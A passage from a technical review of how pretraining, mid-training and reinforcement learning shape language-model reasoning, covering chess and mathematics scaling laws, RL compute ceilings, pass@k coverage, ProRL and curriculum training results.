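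The evidence for the first effect is strong. On puzzles of the third and fourth difficulty levels, the rank correlation between pretraining loss and pass@1 after reinforcement learning had a magnitude of 0.93 at the reference RL compute of 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 0.99 at 10²⁰. At 0.99, sorting the models by pretraining loss puts them in almost exactly the order of their final scores. That figure needs some caution because, by the study's formula for RL compute, the 20-million-parameter runs used less than a tenth of 10²⁰ FLOPs, so their scores at that point are extrapolated from a fitted line.

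The slope is harder to predict. Its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84, and the relationship did not hold on the easiest puzzles, where the best-pretrained models had little left to gain. More pretraining can steepen the curve only while the model still has room to improve. This may explain an apparent conflict with Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who report in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that RL adds less as pretraining covers more of the task.

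Model size may matter even less for the slope than the chess fit suggests. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, but it did not improve more.

To test the joint law, Li and colleagues left out each of the 36 runs in turn, refitted the level and slope terms, and predicted the missing run from its size and token count. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points. It rose to 4.8 points when they left out every 680-million-parameter run and predicted those from the smaller models. The law was better at predicting how high a run would score than how its score would change over the course of the run. For the median run, a flat line at the run's average score fitted better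 than the prediction, partly because some runs barely improved.

### The same pattern in mathematics

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with text, using one model of about 1 billion parameters and a corpus of 200 billion tokens, 70% of it mathematical. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and trained it with GRPO for up to 3,000 steps. As with chess, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss reached higher pass@1 on 500 held-out problems, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

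This makes it less likely that the chess result is specific to chess. But all 14 checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, in which loss fell as the model trained on more tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effects of lower loss and more data. It also doesn't test the effect of model size.

### How to divide a budget

The chess runs suggest that a developer with more compute should put a larger share of it into reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, stopping pretraining early to leave more compute for reinforcement learning didn't help, because the extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for the weaker starting point.

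Part of that rise probably reflects the size of the model. A network with 20 million parameters can learn only so much from more games, so further pretraining adds less and reinforcement learning becomes the better use of the budget. Li and colleagues also used the joint law to estimate the best split when model size grows with the budget. In that case the RL share rose less, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Many nearby splits scored almost as well as the best one, but the range of good splits moved toward reinforcement learning as budgets grew.

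A rising share for reinforcement learning is evidence that pretraining alone doesn't set the pace of progress, but pretraining still matters. If a budget grows tenfold while reinforcement learning's share goes from 20% to 28%, spending on reinforcement learning rises 14-fold and spending on pretraining still rises 9-fold. In these models, neglecting either stage limits what the other can achieve.

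The split is also measured in FLOPs, which don't translate directly into time or money. Reinforcement learning generates its own training data one token at a time, so the same number of operations can take much longer than in pretraining.

### Coverage and the fine-tuning stage

Reinforcement learning raised pass@16 much less than pass@1. In the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then slowly. In the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 further. Among the fine-tuned models, before reinforcement learning began, pretraining loss accounted for 89% of the variation in pass@16, compared with 77% for pass@1. These results are the study's best support for the limit argument, because they suggest that coverage comes mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning mostly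 converts it into single-attempt success.

The fine-tuning stage may partly explain the flat curves. Bansal and colleagues trained checkpoints of their 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. When they fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions first, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then slipped during reinforcement learning. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, leaving little to discover during reinforcement learning.

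Direct training also worked after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs with different random seeds failed to improve. A starting success rate of 2% is high enough for a fair number of training groups to contain a success.

Pass@32 results can't settle whether the gain is permanent, because many of the crossovers in the Tsinghua study appeared only with more attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 12 billion and 14 billion parameters with up to 1,024 attempts. Coverage rose on some benchmarks and fell on others, and in mathematics it usually fell.

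### Which moves training promotes

Researchers can also look closely at how a chess model's choices change, because every position has a short list of legal moves. Li and colleagues sampled 128 reasoning traces per puzzle from a 50-million-parameter model, averaged the probability it gave each move, and compared these averages before and after reinforcement learning.

Training that only sharpened the model would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale the results to add up to 1. The best-fitting power after 750 updates was 1.35, so the model became more decisive on average. But this uniform sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after training, and the rest varied from position to position.

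On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised correct moves from a probability below 5% into the top three, which Li and colleagues call tail discovery. It also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This second pattern resembles the locked prompts that Yang found in mathematics, where training entrenched a tempting mistake.

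One puzzle from the hardest level shows how each training stage changed the model's move probabilities. The pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a single wrong move and almost none to the correct one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many candidates. Reinforcement learning then made the correct move the most probable, though a different wrong move also kept a substantial share.

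Tail discovery is weaker evidence for new abilities than its name suggests. A model that plays a move 4% of the time will play it at least once in 28% of groups of eight rollouts, so GRPO can find and reinforce that move in the ordinary way. But if a puzzle's solution needs three moves at 4% each, the model will solve it about once in 16,000 attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded for solving that puzzle. The test puzzles were not in the training set, however, so any improvement on them came by transfer from other puzzles. Transfer is the way around step 3 of the limit argument, but here wrong habits transferred as well as right ones.

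After training, the models' reasoning traces also contained more alternatives at each point and better proposed moves, but they extended no further ahead in the game.

### Ceilings that depend on the method

The joint law describes a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute, which has no ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off:

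R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R_0 is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the rise is. The chess law approximates the middle of this S-shaped curve with a straight line. Li and colleagues chose a straight line because most of their runs ended before leveling off.

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of that run had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the second half followed the curve closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually reach 100%.

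Khatri and colleagues found that different RL methods applied to the same base model leveled off at different performance levels, so the base model alone does not fix the ceiling. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%, and three repeated runs of their final recipe suggest that such estimates have an error of about 2 percentage points. A different loss function, larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling.

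These results show that the base model alone doesn't determine the ceiling, but they leave open whether it sets an upper limit that better methods come closer to reaching. The precision change, for example, fixed a numerical mismatch between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them, so the lower ceiling was partly due to a malfunction. When Khatri and colleagues tested variants of their final recipe with one choice undone in each, most leveled off at about the same performance. But allowing longer answers raised the ceiling even with the final recipe, so the base model alone didn't determine that level either.

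Model size had a large effect in the same study. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute, and its performance was on track to level off far higher.

The chess study held the RL method constant and varied pretraining. Li and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to ten runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the only size they had trained long enough for performance to level off. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. Better pretraining therefore raised the ceiling, as better RL methods had for a single pretrained model. Ceilings for the larger chess models remain unknown because finding them would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

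*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models trained on chess with reinforcement learning leveled off well below human experts, and suggests that they had seen too little chess in pretraining. Fine-tuning them first on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3 didn't help. But the choice of fine-tuning data can matter. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of chess data and found that measurements taken just after fine-tuning predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Their model surpassed the leading open reasoning models at chess.

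### What the curves imply about nines

A linear relationship between pass@1 and the logarithm of RL compute cannot hold near 100%, and even below that it gives implausible estimates of the compute needed for high reliability. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 90% and gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Under the linear law, reaching 99% would take 63 times as much compute, but going from 99% to 99.9% would take only another 1.5 times as much, and going from there to 99.99% only 4% more. Li and colleagues present the law as a local approximation and warn against reading it as evidence of unlimited improvement.

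On the S-shaped curve, the number of nines depends almost entirely on the ceiling A, because the failure rate can never fall below 1 − A. If A were exactly 1, the failure rate would shrink in proportion to 1/C^B as compute C grew. Khatri and colleagues found a B of about 1.7 in their longest run, so each tenfold increase in compute would add about 1.7 nines. But a fit with an error of 2 points in A can't distinguish a ceiling of 98% from one of 100%.

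Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a law to the failure rate itself, which makes it the easiest of the three to read in nines:

log(failure rate) = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out mathematics problems. The exponent k grows with model size but levels off:

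k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

Cutting failures tenfold takes 10^(1/k) times as much RL compute. For the 72-billion-parameter base model, the fitted values of k are 0.11 to 0.12, so a tenfold cut would take more than 100 million times as much compute. Even for an infinitely large model, the most favorable compute fit gives a factor of about 4 million.

| Fitted law | What happens as RL compute grows | What another nine takes |
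|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, straight line | pass@1 gains a fixed number of points per tenfold increase | less and less, until the line passes 100% |
| Khatri and colleagues, S-shaped curve | pass@1 levels off at A | little compute if A is 1, and unreachable if A is too low |
| Tan and colleagues, power law | failures fall by a fixed percentage per tenfold increase | the same enormous factor every time |

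Short training runs can't show whether a straight line or an S-shaped curve is right. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs and found the fits nearly identical. When they continued the runs to 350 steps, almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and programming leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise reports that no single straight line of this kind describes the best results throughout training in the game Craftax.

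Larger pretrained models start with fewer failures, but the gain is modest when counted in nines. After Tan and colleagues trained their base models to convergence, the failure rate was 93% at 0.5 billion parameters and 39% at 72 billion, an improvement of less than half of one nine for a 144-fold increase in size.

The chess law suggests a similar limit for pretraining. Li and colleagues estimated that the loss on human games could never fall below about 0.41, however large the model or the corpus. Putting that value into f(L) gives a pass@1 of about 68% on the middle-difficulty puzzles at 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL compute. This extrapolates far beyond the law's data, but if the law holds, even perfect pretraining would leave the model short of 90%, its first nine, at that level of RL compute.

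All three laws also describe average pass rates, which don't show how many tasks a model solves reliably. The chess averages leave out the hardest level because the models rarely solved any of its puzzles. Those 320 puzzles make up 22% of the test set, so a model that solved every other puzzle but none of these would score 78% on the full set.

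## Experiments that change what the base model has seen

The chess models differed in size and in number of training games, but the games were all of one kind. A developer can also change the content of the training data, which may be a much cheaper way to add coverage. If so, step 5 of the limit argument fails, because better data could add a nine of reliability without a larger pretraining run.

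### Problems with a known training history

Outsiders rarely know what was in a language model's pretraining data, so they can't tell whether reinforcement learning taught it something new. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University avoided this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating the whole corpus themselves. Each problem begins as a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, which a template turns into a word problem about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty and the template sets the context, so the researchers could change them separately.

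A model with 100 million parameters was pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the answer were right, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. Within 128 attempts, the pretrained model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO to this model, using a different range of difficulty in each run. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every run raised pass@1 but none raised pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. They call the 11 to 14 range the model's "edge of competence", where it fails most attempts but not all. When they trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward hardly moved, as we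 would expect if nearly every group of rollouts contained only failures.

The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations contradicts step 3 of the limit argument. The pretrained model had almost never solved such problems, and the training set only had problems with 11 to 14 operations. The model must have learned something from these easier problems that helped it solve the harder ones. However, pretraining had covered the individual operations, so the base model needed coverage of those operations but not of whole solutions.

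This is a gain in coverage, which is much weaker than reliability. A model that solves each problem only about once in 235 attempts has a pass@128 of 42%.

Zhang and colleagues think their result reconciles the Tsinghua study with studies that found new abilities. They argue that the Tsinghua group tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well, so reinforcement learning could only sharpen existing abilities. This explanation is only partly convincing. In the synthetic experiment, pass@128 on covered problems was already close to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise. In the Tsinghua group's training runs, the base model's pass@256 on held-out problems was only 69%, which left room to improve, yet reinforcement learning hardly raised it. Those problems may have been a poor match for the model's edge of competence.

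### How much exposure a new context needs

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with two operations. They then ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length. When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve the longer ones. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

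The 1% figure depends on which problem lengths pretraining covers. When the school problems in pretraining covered all lengths, a 0.1% share was enough for strong transfer, even with no school problems in reinforcement learning. When pretraining included only the shortest ones, at 1%, the reinforcement learning data also had to include school problems. Making up 1% or less of that data with school problems brought little transfer, while about 10% raised pass@128 by more than 76 points.

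It also matters whether the model needs a certain share of the corpus or a certain number of examples. One percent of this corpus is about 100 million tokens. If every unfamiliar context needed 1% of the data, a corpus of any size could hold at most 100 of them. If each needed 100 million tokens instead, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could hold 150,000, and the size of the pretraining run would matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues used the same corpus size throughout, so their experiment can't distinguish these cases.

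### Mid-training and reinforcement learning on one budget

Developers can change what a model has seen without restarting pretraining. Zhang and colleagues mid-trained the model pretrained on 2 to 10 operations on worked solutions, mostly to problems with 11 to 14 operations. They divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning on the same range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

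Spending 80% of the compute on mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while spending 80% on reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on the harder problems.

The advantage in coverage disappeared at larger budgets. Once the budget reached the equivalent of 8.4 billion training tokens, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Mid-training therefore seems to have saved compute here without raising the limit on what the model could solve, at least on problems whose parts the model already knew.

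### Ten billion more tokens, or four times the parameters

Bansal and colleagues made a similar comparison with ordinary text. About a fifth of their original 50 billion tokens was mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by a reported 5% to 10% over the base checkpoints, both at one attempt and at 32. The model still never caught up with a copy fine-tuned on worked solutions.

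Bansal and colleagues found that quadrupling the model's size without changing the corpus did not increase that gain. They also pretrained a model of the original size with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics and reasoning mixed in. This model gained substantially more, and reinforcement learning alone matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. They plot these gains without listing the values, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

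Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so training on the extra data took about 20% more compute than the original run, and training the larger model took about 300% more. The extra data still helped reinforcement learning more than the larger model did, which is the best evidence in this study against step 5.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The extra data included more than 1.1 billion tokens of solutions to problems in the style of MATH, the benchmark used for testing, so some of the benefit came from practice on problems like those in the test. No run added 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which would probably have helped much less but would have separated the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. A larger model trained on the same corpus is also not a full test of scale, because real pretraining runs usually grow in both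 parameters and tokens, and in the chess scaling law tokens had more influence than parameters on the gain from reinforcement learning.

Extra sampling did not replace the missing data. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems that it had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts, drawing either 5 or 64 rollouts per problem. Both settings ended with similar pass@k. The model learned more from each problem with 64 rollouts, but this took so much more compute that using 5 was usually more efficient.

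Worked solutions helped more when each problem had many of them. On grade-school mathematics, a model fine-tuned on about 23 different solutions per problem beat the model trained with reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32, while a model fine-tuned on one solution per problem only matched it. Varied solutions seem to add coverage that a model doesn't get from sampling its own.

### Predicting whether training will work

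Across all these checkpoints, a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning went with a higher pass@k after it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers measure pass@k as a low-compute check before starting a run. They measured it on the test problems, and it predicts the final score, not the amount of improvement. A model that starts ahead can finish ahead without improving more, as the 4-billion-parameter model did.

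A checkpoint's pass@k also does not determine the outcome of post-training. Two post-training runs from the same checkpoint, pretrained on 4 billion tokens, differed only in their random seed and had almost identical training rewards. One improved greatly on the test problems, while the other barely improved at pass@1 and got worse at pass@32. This difference disappeared for checkpoints pretrained on at least 10 billion tokens.

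### Mid-training on released models

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM, 2026) tested the same idea on seven released models with 3 billion to 24 billion parameters. Each model got about 27 billion tokens of mid-training on a mixture of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so mid-training added less than 0.2% to that model's total. The table gives pass@1 for five of the models before any reinforcement learning.

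| Model | Parameters | MATH500, before and after mid-training | AIME 2024, before and after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4 Micro | 3 billion | 50.4% → 79.4% | 16.1% → 27.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 1.7% → 70.7% | 0.0% → 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 6.5% → 73.5% | 0.1% → 16.5% |
| Granite-3.3 | 8 billion | 26.1% → 81.1% | 0.5% → 37.2% |
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 26.9% → 80.8% | 0.8% → 32.9% |

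The 3-billion-parameter model with mid-training scored far above the 24-billion-parameter model without it. Some of this gap probably comes from how the models present their answers. A base model may ramble or leave its answer unmarked, and Mistral-7B's score of 1.7% suggests that it often did. Pass@1 alone can't show how much of the gain came from new coverage.

The results of the later reinforcement learning are better evidence. Runwal and colleagues also ran it on four of the base models without mid-training. AIME scores stayed low for three of them, and close to zero for two of those. The fourth, Nemotron-H, whose pretraining may have included more mathematics, made moderate progress. Granite-3.3's final mathematics score was about 37 points lower without mid-training than with it.

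A model's score can be a poor guide to what mid-training has added. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, Mistral-7B scored 26.9% before mid-training and 24.1% after, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Reinforcement learning then raised the mid-trained version's score by 19 points and lowered the original's. In these experiments, changing the mix of reinforcement learning problems moved the overall average by less than 2 points, much less than changing the mid-training data did.

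*OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training In the Era of RL Scaling*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, examines why base models from the Llama and Qwen families respond very differently to the same kind of reinforcement learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, mid-training on structured reasoning data brought Llama's results close to those of the stronger Qwen models.

### Can chosen data reach the later nines?

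These experiments show that the limit argument can hold for reinforcement learning without holding for pretraining scale. Reward training may need some existing ability to strengthen, but a developer who knows what is missing can supply it with a small amount of data. The case for small, targeted datasets is much weaker for the gaps that separate 99% from 99.9% reliability, because developers have to find those gaps before they can fill them. Large general corpora may cover many rare tasks that nobody would have thought to target.

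Targeted data also has diminishing returns. When Runwal and colleagues trained Granite-4 Micro on 10.5 billion tokens of mathematics and code, its average score on mathematics contests chosen to be hard rose from 26.3% to 40.2%. Tripling the amount of data raised the score only to 42.4%.

Training on new data can also make a model worse at other tasks. Mid-training on short documents cut Granite-3.3's score on a test of retrieval from very long texts from 59.1 to 6.5. Averaging its weights with the original model's and then training further on long texts brought the score back to 42.2. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions lowered the average score on six unrelated benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left those scores about the same. A developer who wants 99.9% reliability across everything users ask therefore can't judge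 new data only by the tasks it was meant to improve.

Which model writes the data also matters. IBM's mixture included about 2 billion tokens of reasoning from the Open-R1 project, written by DeepSeek-R1. Mid-training of this kind is partly distillation, which the developer of the best model can't use in the same way. That developer can train on its own model's output instead, and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a small gain from doing so. After a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on solutions it had written using a list of problem-solving heuristics, its pass@64 on MATH500 rose from 87.8% to 88.9%.

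### Base models that have already learned to reason

Training on R1's solutions before reinforcement learning raises a problem for the whole argument, which assumes that pretraining first supplies coverage and reinforcement learning then draws on it. Many models released as "base" models have already been through mid-training on written reasoning.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) examines Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's mid-training data include synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which open with the word "Okay". When the researchers made the base model begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", then let it continue freely, its pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. A large part of what reinforcement learning taught this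 model seems to have been how to begin an answer. In the researchers' own GRPO run, training raised the probability of the opening full stop and blank line from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed the model's later choices much less.

To test whether the training data had created this habit, Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% after mid-training on the unchanged data. "Okay" already helped somewhat before mid-training, so mid-training was not the only source of the habit. They also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so this explanation doesn't fit every base model.

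Some developers have merged the stages further. The technical report *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a small model that learned from about 350 billion tokens of educational web text and then about 250 billion tokens of synthetic reasoning, which made up more than 40% of its main training data. *It's All Training* (2026) covers models that learn from the same kind of synthetic data in a single stage, with no post-training. Removing the reasoning traces from the training data of a 600-million-parameter version lowered its score on a set of nuclear-science questions from 45% to 35%.

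Reinforcement learning can also be used earlier in training. NVIDIA's *RLP* makes it part of pretraining, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues) applies it to pretraining text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that adding written thoughts to mid-training text improved the results of later reinforcement learning, and that a round of reinforcement learning during mid-training improved them further.

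This makes comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version hard to interpret. If an earlier model's reinforcement learning shaped the pretraining data, its effects are counted as part of the base model's ability. Only the latest round is counted as reinforcement learning, which may be why it seems only to sharpen what the base model could already do.

The same route could weaken the limit itself. Suppose a developer runs the long search that a rarely solved task requires once, checks the solution, and puts many variations of it into the next model's training data. The next base model may then solve the task often enough for ordinary training groups to include a success, even without a larger pretraining run. This can't help with tasks that no model ever solves or whose solutions nobody can check, and none of these studies measured how much coverage passes from one generation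 of models to the next in this way.

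## Training runs that solved tasks the base model never solved

Mid-training and distillation add coverage by training a model on text from other sources. Reinforcement learning would challenge the limit argument more directly if it could take a model from never solving a task to solving it often. Since May 2025, several groups have reported such cases, on tasks from logic puzzles to contest mathematics. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on how many attempts the model got before training, and on what it learned from while every attempt was failing.

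### ProRL

NVIDIA published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) in May 2025. ProRL reports many tasks on which the trained model reached a pass rate of 100%, though the starting model never solved them, however many times it was sampled. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training recipe. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs. The 136,000 training problems included 40,000 in mathematics, 24,000 in programming, 25,000 in science and 37,000 logic puzzles of 96 kinds. The rest tested whether the model followed instructions.

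Long runs often stall because the model's attempts become too alike for GRPO to learn from. To prevent this, the NVIDIA team sampled at a high temperature, loosened the clipping rule for improbable tokens and kept a small KL penalty. That penalty restricts the model more as it moves away from its reference copy, so when scores fell or stopped rising, the team replaced the reference copy with a recent snapshot and restarted the optimizer. After several resets, the penalty no longer kept the model close to its starting point.

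The average puzzle score rose by a reported 54.8%, but part of the gain came from formatting. The starting model kept putting its answers in mathematical box notation instead of the tags the puzzles required, so it did badly even on simple arithmetic. If the checker rejects an answer's format, more sampling won't reveal that the model can solve the problem. The puzzles also gave partial credit, so a group of sampled answers with no full solution could still produce a training update.

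Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the puzzles that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the starting model. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. Eight other kinds of puzzle showed the same pattern. On three more, the starting model solved more problems than ProRL when both had many attempts. In one of these, a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL's success rate was 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL reached only 30% and the starting model reached 40%.

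ProRL's best evidence for boundary expansion comes from three kinds of puzzle: a one-dimensional pattern task, a box-moving task and a task of coloring graphs with 20 vertices. It kept its lead on all three at the largest budget tested.

### Nesov's reply

Nesov did not think NVIDIA's data refuted the Tsinghua study. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so the comparison could not separate what the pretrained model could do from what those solutions had drawn out of it. NVIDIA also compared the final model with an intermediate checkpoint that, in his view, came too late in training to show where the original crossover was. In some plots, the final model did worse than the intermediate one at very high k. He added that NVIDIA's main figure plotted pass@16, which can keep rising without exceeding the pass rate at the crossover.

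ProRL started from a distilled model, so its results can't show what pretraining alone makes possible. But distillation had probably already widened that model's coverage, which left reinforcement learning fewer tasks to add.

Later measurements support the objection about high k. Wu and colleagues counted 48 tasks gained and 175 lost for ProRL's second release, which had trained for 3,000 steps. On the same 3,404 tasks, the first release gained 36 and lost 163. Each release solved 2,436 tasks, though not all the same ones. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and the first release solved 83.3%, which fits the certified crossover that the 2026 audit found for ProRL.

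A few of the gains do look real. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, five physics gains passed Yang's checks, and two of them came from ProRL's second release. But across 16 models, longer training hardly predicted more such gains.

Nesov accepted that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that its base model can't do at all, if the tasks are simple enough. He doubted that current methods could do this for interesting problems.

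### A puzzle that a model learned suddenly

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) designed tasks that no model could have seen in pretraining. They based the tasks on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a text language for writing the factories, which the prompt explains, and a program checks each factory against a set of test tapes. In HAS, the family of puzzles they studied most, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue followed by three reds.

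The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test problems, or 12,800 attempts in total, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for passing every test, made no progress.

They then rewarded each factory for the share of tests it passed. Suppose four factories pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests. The GRPO formula gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model learns from the group even though none passed every test. Partial credit alone wasn't enough, because the score leveled off after about 100 steps with fewer than 1 factory in 10,000 passing every test.

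But it worked as a warm-up. Sun and colleagues continued training from that checkpoint with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of factories passed every test, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%. They call this jump grokking, a term for sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress, and interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy.

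The success rate can appear to rise suddenly without the model suddenly discovering a solution. Each step sampled 768 factories, so even a success rate of 0.1% would yield a success in most steps, and GRPO very strongly reinforces a lone success in a group of 16. If training multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor per step, the climb from 0.01% to 1% takes about as long as the climb from 1% to 50%. The first climb is barely visible on an ordinary graph, so the second looks sudden.

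The strategy may not have been new either. In a failed attempt from before training, published by Sun and colleagues, the model already planned to track how much of the sequence it had matched, which is the standard method. But it left out a required keyword and rejected the tape at the first mismatch instead of starting the match again. After training, the model solved the same problem with the same plan and made neither mistake. In this example, training taught the model how to use an unfamiliar language to implement a method it already knew.

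Practice on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only with the right puzzles. After some basic puzzles, one model practiced on pattern-matching puzzles and another on about equally hard puzzles that involved comparing binary numbers. The model that practiced pattern matching then mastered HAS almost completely, while the other model's success rate stayed low.

Even the warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles that require adding colors to the front of the tape with tools that can only add them to the back. The share of tests passed rose a little and then leveled off, and no factory passed them all. Partial credit helps only if factories that pass more tests are also closer to a correct design, which may not be true here.

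### Curriculum training with a teacher's help

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on contest mathematics in three rounds. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times to measure which ones it can solve and how often. It then learns from a teacher's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it can solve. Finally, it trains with GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

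That range normally includes problems the model solves some of the time, because a batch of unsolved problems would consist mostly of groups of attempts with no successes. Training on the easier problems can raise the success rate on related harder ones until the model occasionally solves those too. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect without a teacher, using synthetic word problems.

Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The table counts the test problems that each model failed in all 256 attempts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

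| Starting model | Unsolved before | Unsolved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 39 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 38 | 53 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 44 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 170 | 101 | 90 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 161 | 128 | 39 | 6 |

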